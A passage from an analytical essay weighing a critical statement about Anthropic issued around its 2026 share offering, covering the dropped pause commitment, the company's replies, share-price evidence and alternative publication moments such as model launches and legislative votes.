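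Anthropic's dropping the promise in February also does not mean it did what the promise forbade. METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Anthropic's July models was low. The change matters mainly for what Anthropic might do with a more dangerous model.

### Anthropic's answers

Anthropic has mostly answered its critics in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Amodei said at the market debut that an "obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start. Neither remark addresses the dropped commitment.

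In September, the company had defended itself more specifically after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Citing the policy was fair, but after February, having the policy was no longer enough to establish whether Anthropic would stop alone.

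Anthropic has a better defence against the charge of "safety branding". Alexander made it a month before the statement, in reply to commentators who thought AI companies' warnings were a ploy to raise their share prices or capture regulators. He argued that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that unaffiliated experts were just as concerned. That is good evidence that Amodei's fears are sincere. But a company can use a sincere belief to recruit staff and attract investors, so this defence is only partial.

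### What the timing achieved

The statement got press coverage, but reporters were already linking Anthropic's offering to safety. CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* described the company as going ahead despite growing concerns about AI going rogue. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on self-improving AI. CAIS probably added some famous names and a quotable sentence to the story, but nobody can tell how much of the coverage was due to it.

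The statement came too late to affect what Anthropic told investors before they bought. The filings already contained the warning about existential risk and the disclosure about accelerated research. The statement also did not stop the sale. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR.

Share prices are very weak evidence about the statement's effect. The table combines figures from Hiscott and Hendrycks, from Nolan, and from a December Fortune article on OpenAI's slowing revenue growth.

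| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's approximate value |
| --- | --- |
| At the offer price | $1.5 trillion |
| Close on 19 November | $1.76 trillion |
| 28 November | Closer to $1 trillion |
| 4 December | $2.2 trillion, from a share price about 45% above the offer |

Anyone who credits the statement with the fall in late November has to explain the 17% rise on the day after its release, and the recovery in December. Economists usually try to isolate the effect of an announcement by calculating

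abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the wider market

Estimating the expected return requires a record of how the share normally moves with the market. Anthropic had no such record, because its shares had never traded. The statement also contained little news, since the policy change was nine months old. Even a clear fall in the share price would be ambiguous, because investors might believe that Anthropic is dangerous or might only expect the criticism to bring regulation. Some might pay more for a company that no longer promises to stop.

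### Other moments to publish

Critics who choose a date also choose an audience, and each audience has different decisions to make.

| Moment | Who is listening | What they can decide | Time for the company to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share offering | Investors and the financial press | Whether to buy, and at what price | A day in this case, though weeks are possible |
| Model launch | Users, business customers and technical journalists | Whether to use the model | Often days, while the launch is still news |
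| Legislative vote | Legislators and their staff | What the law requires of every developer | Often weeks, but sometimes hours for a late amendment |

An offering attracts a lot of attention, but investors mainly ask whether a risk will cost them money. A catastrophe would also harm people who never bought a share, so selling the stock is a poor way to prevent one. The day before trading is also a bad time to influence investors, since large buyers normally place their orders before then. Mowshowitz noted on 27 October that Anthropic's filing was public. If CAIS had published that week, investors would have had three weeks to question the company, and Anthropic would have had time to reply in detail. Companies also tend to follow legal advice to say little beyond their prospectus around an offering, so a vague reply then is weak evidence that they have no better one.

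A model launch is a good time for narrower complaints, such as The Midas Project's about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the company can in principle fix the problem. But critics usually don't see the system card until the model is on sale. Timing a general charge that a company is unsafe to a launch adds little, because the charge doesn't depend on any one model.

A legislative vote would probably have been the best occasion for the charges about lobbying and broken pledges. Legislators can turn a voluntary pause into a legal duty that also binds Anthropic's rivals, which would remove the company's main reason for dropping the pause. Anthropic had also sent them its draft bill. But legislators need a specific proposal, and the statement asks its readers only to "reject" the company's attempt to amass power. The British lawmakers who wrote to Google did make specific requests, so anyone could later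 check which ones Google had met.
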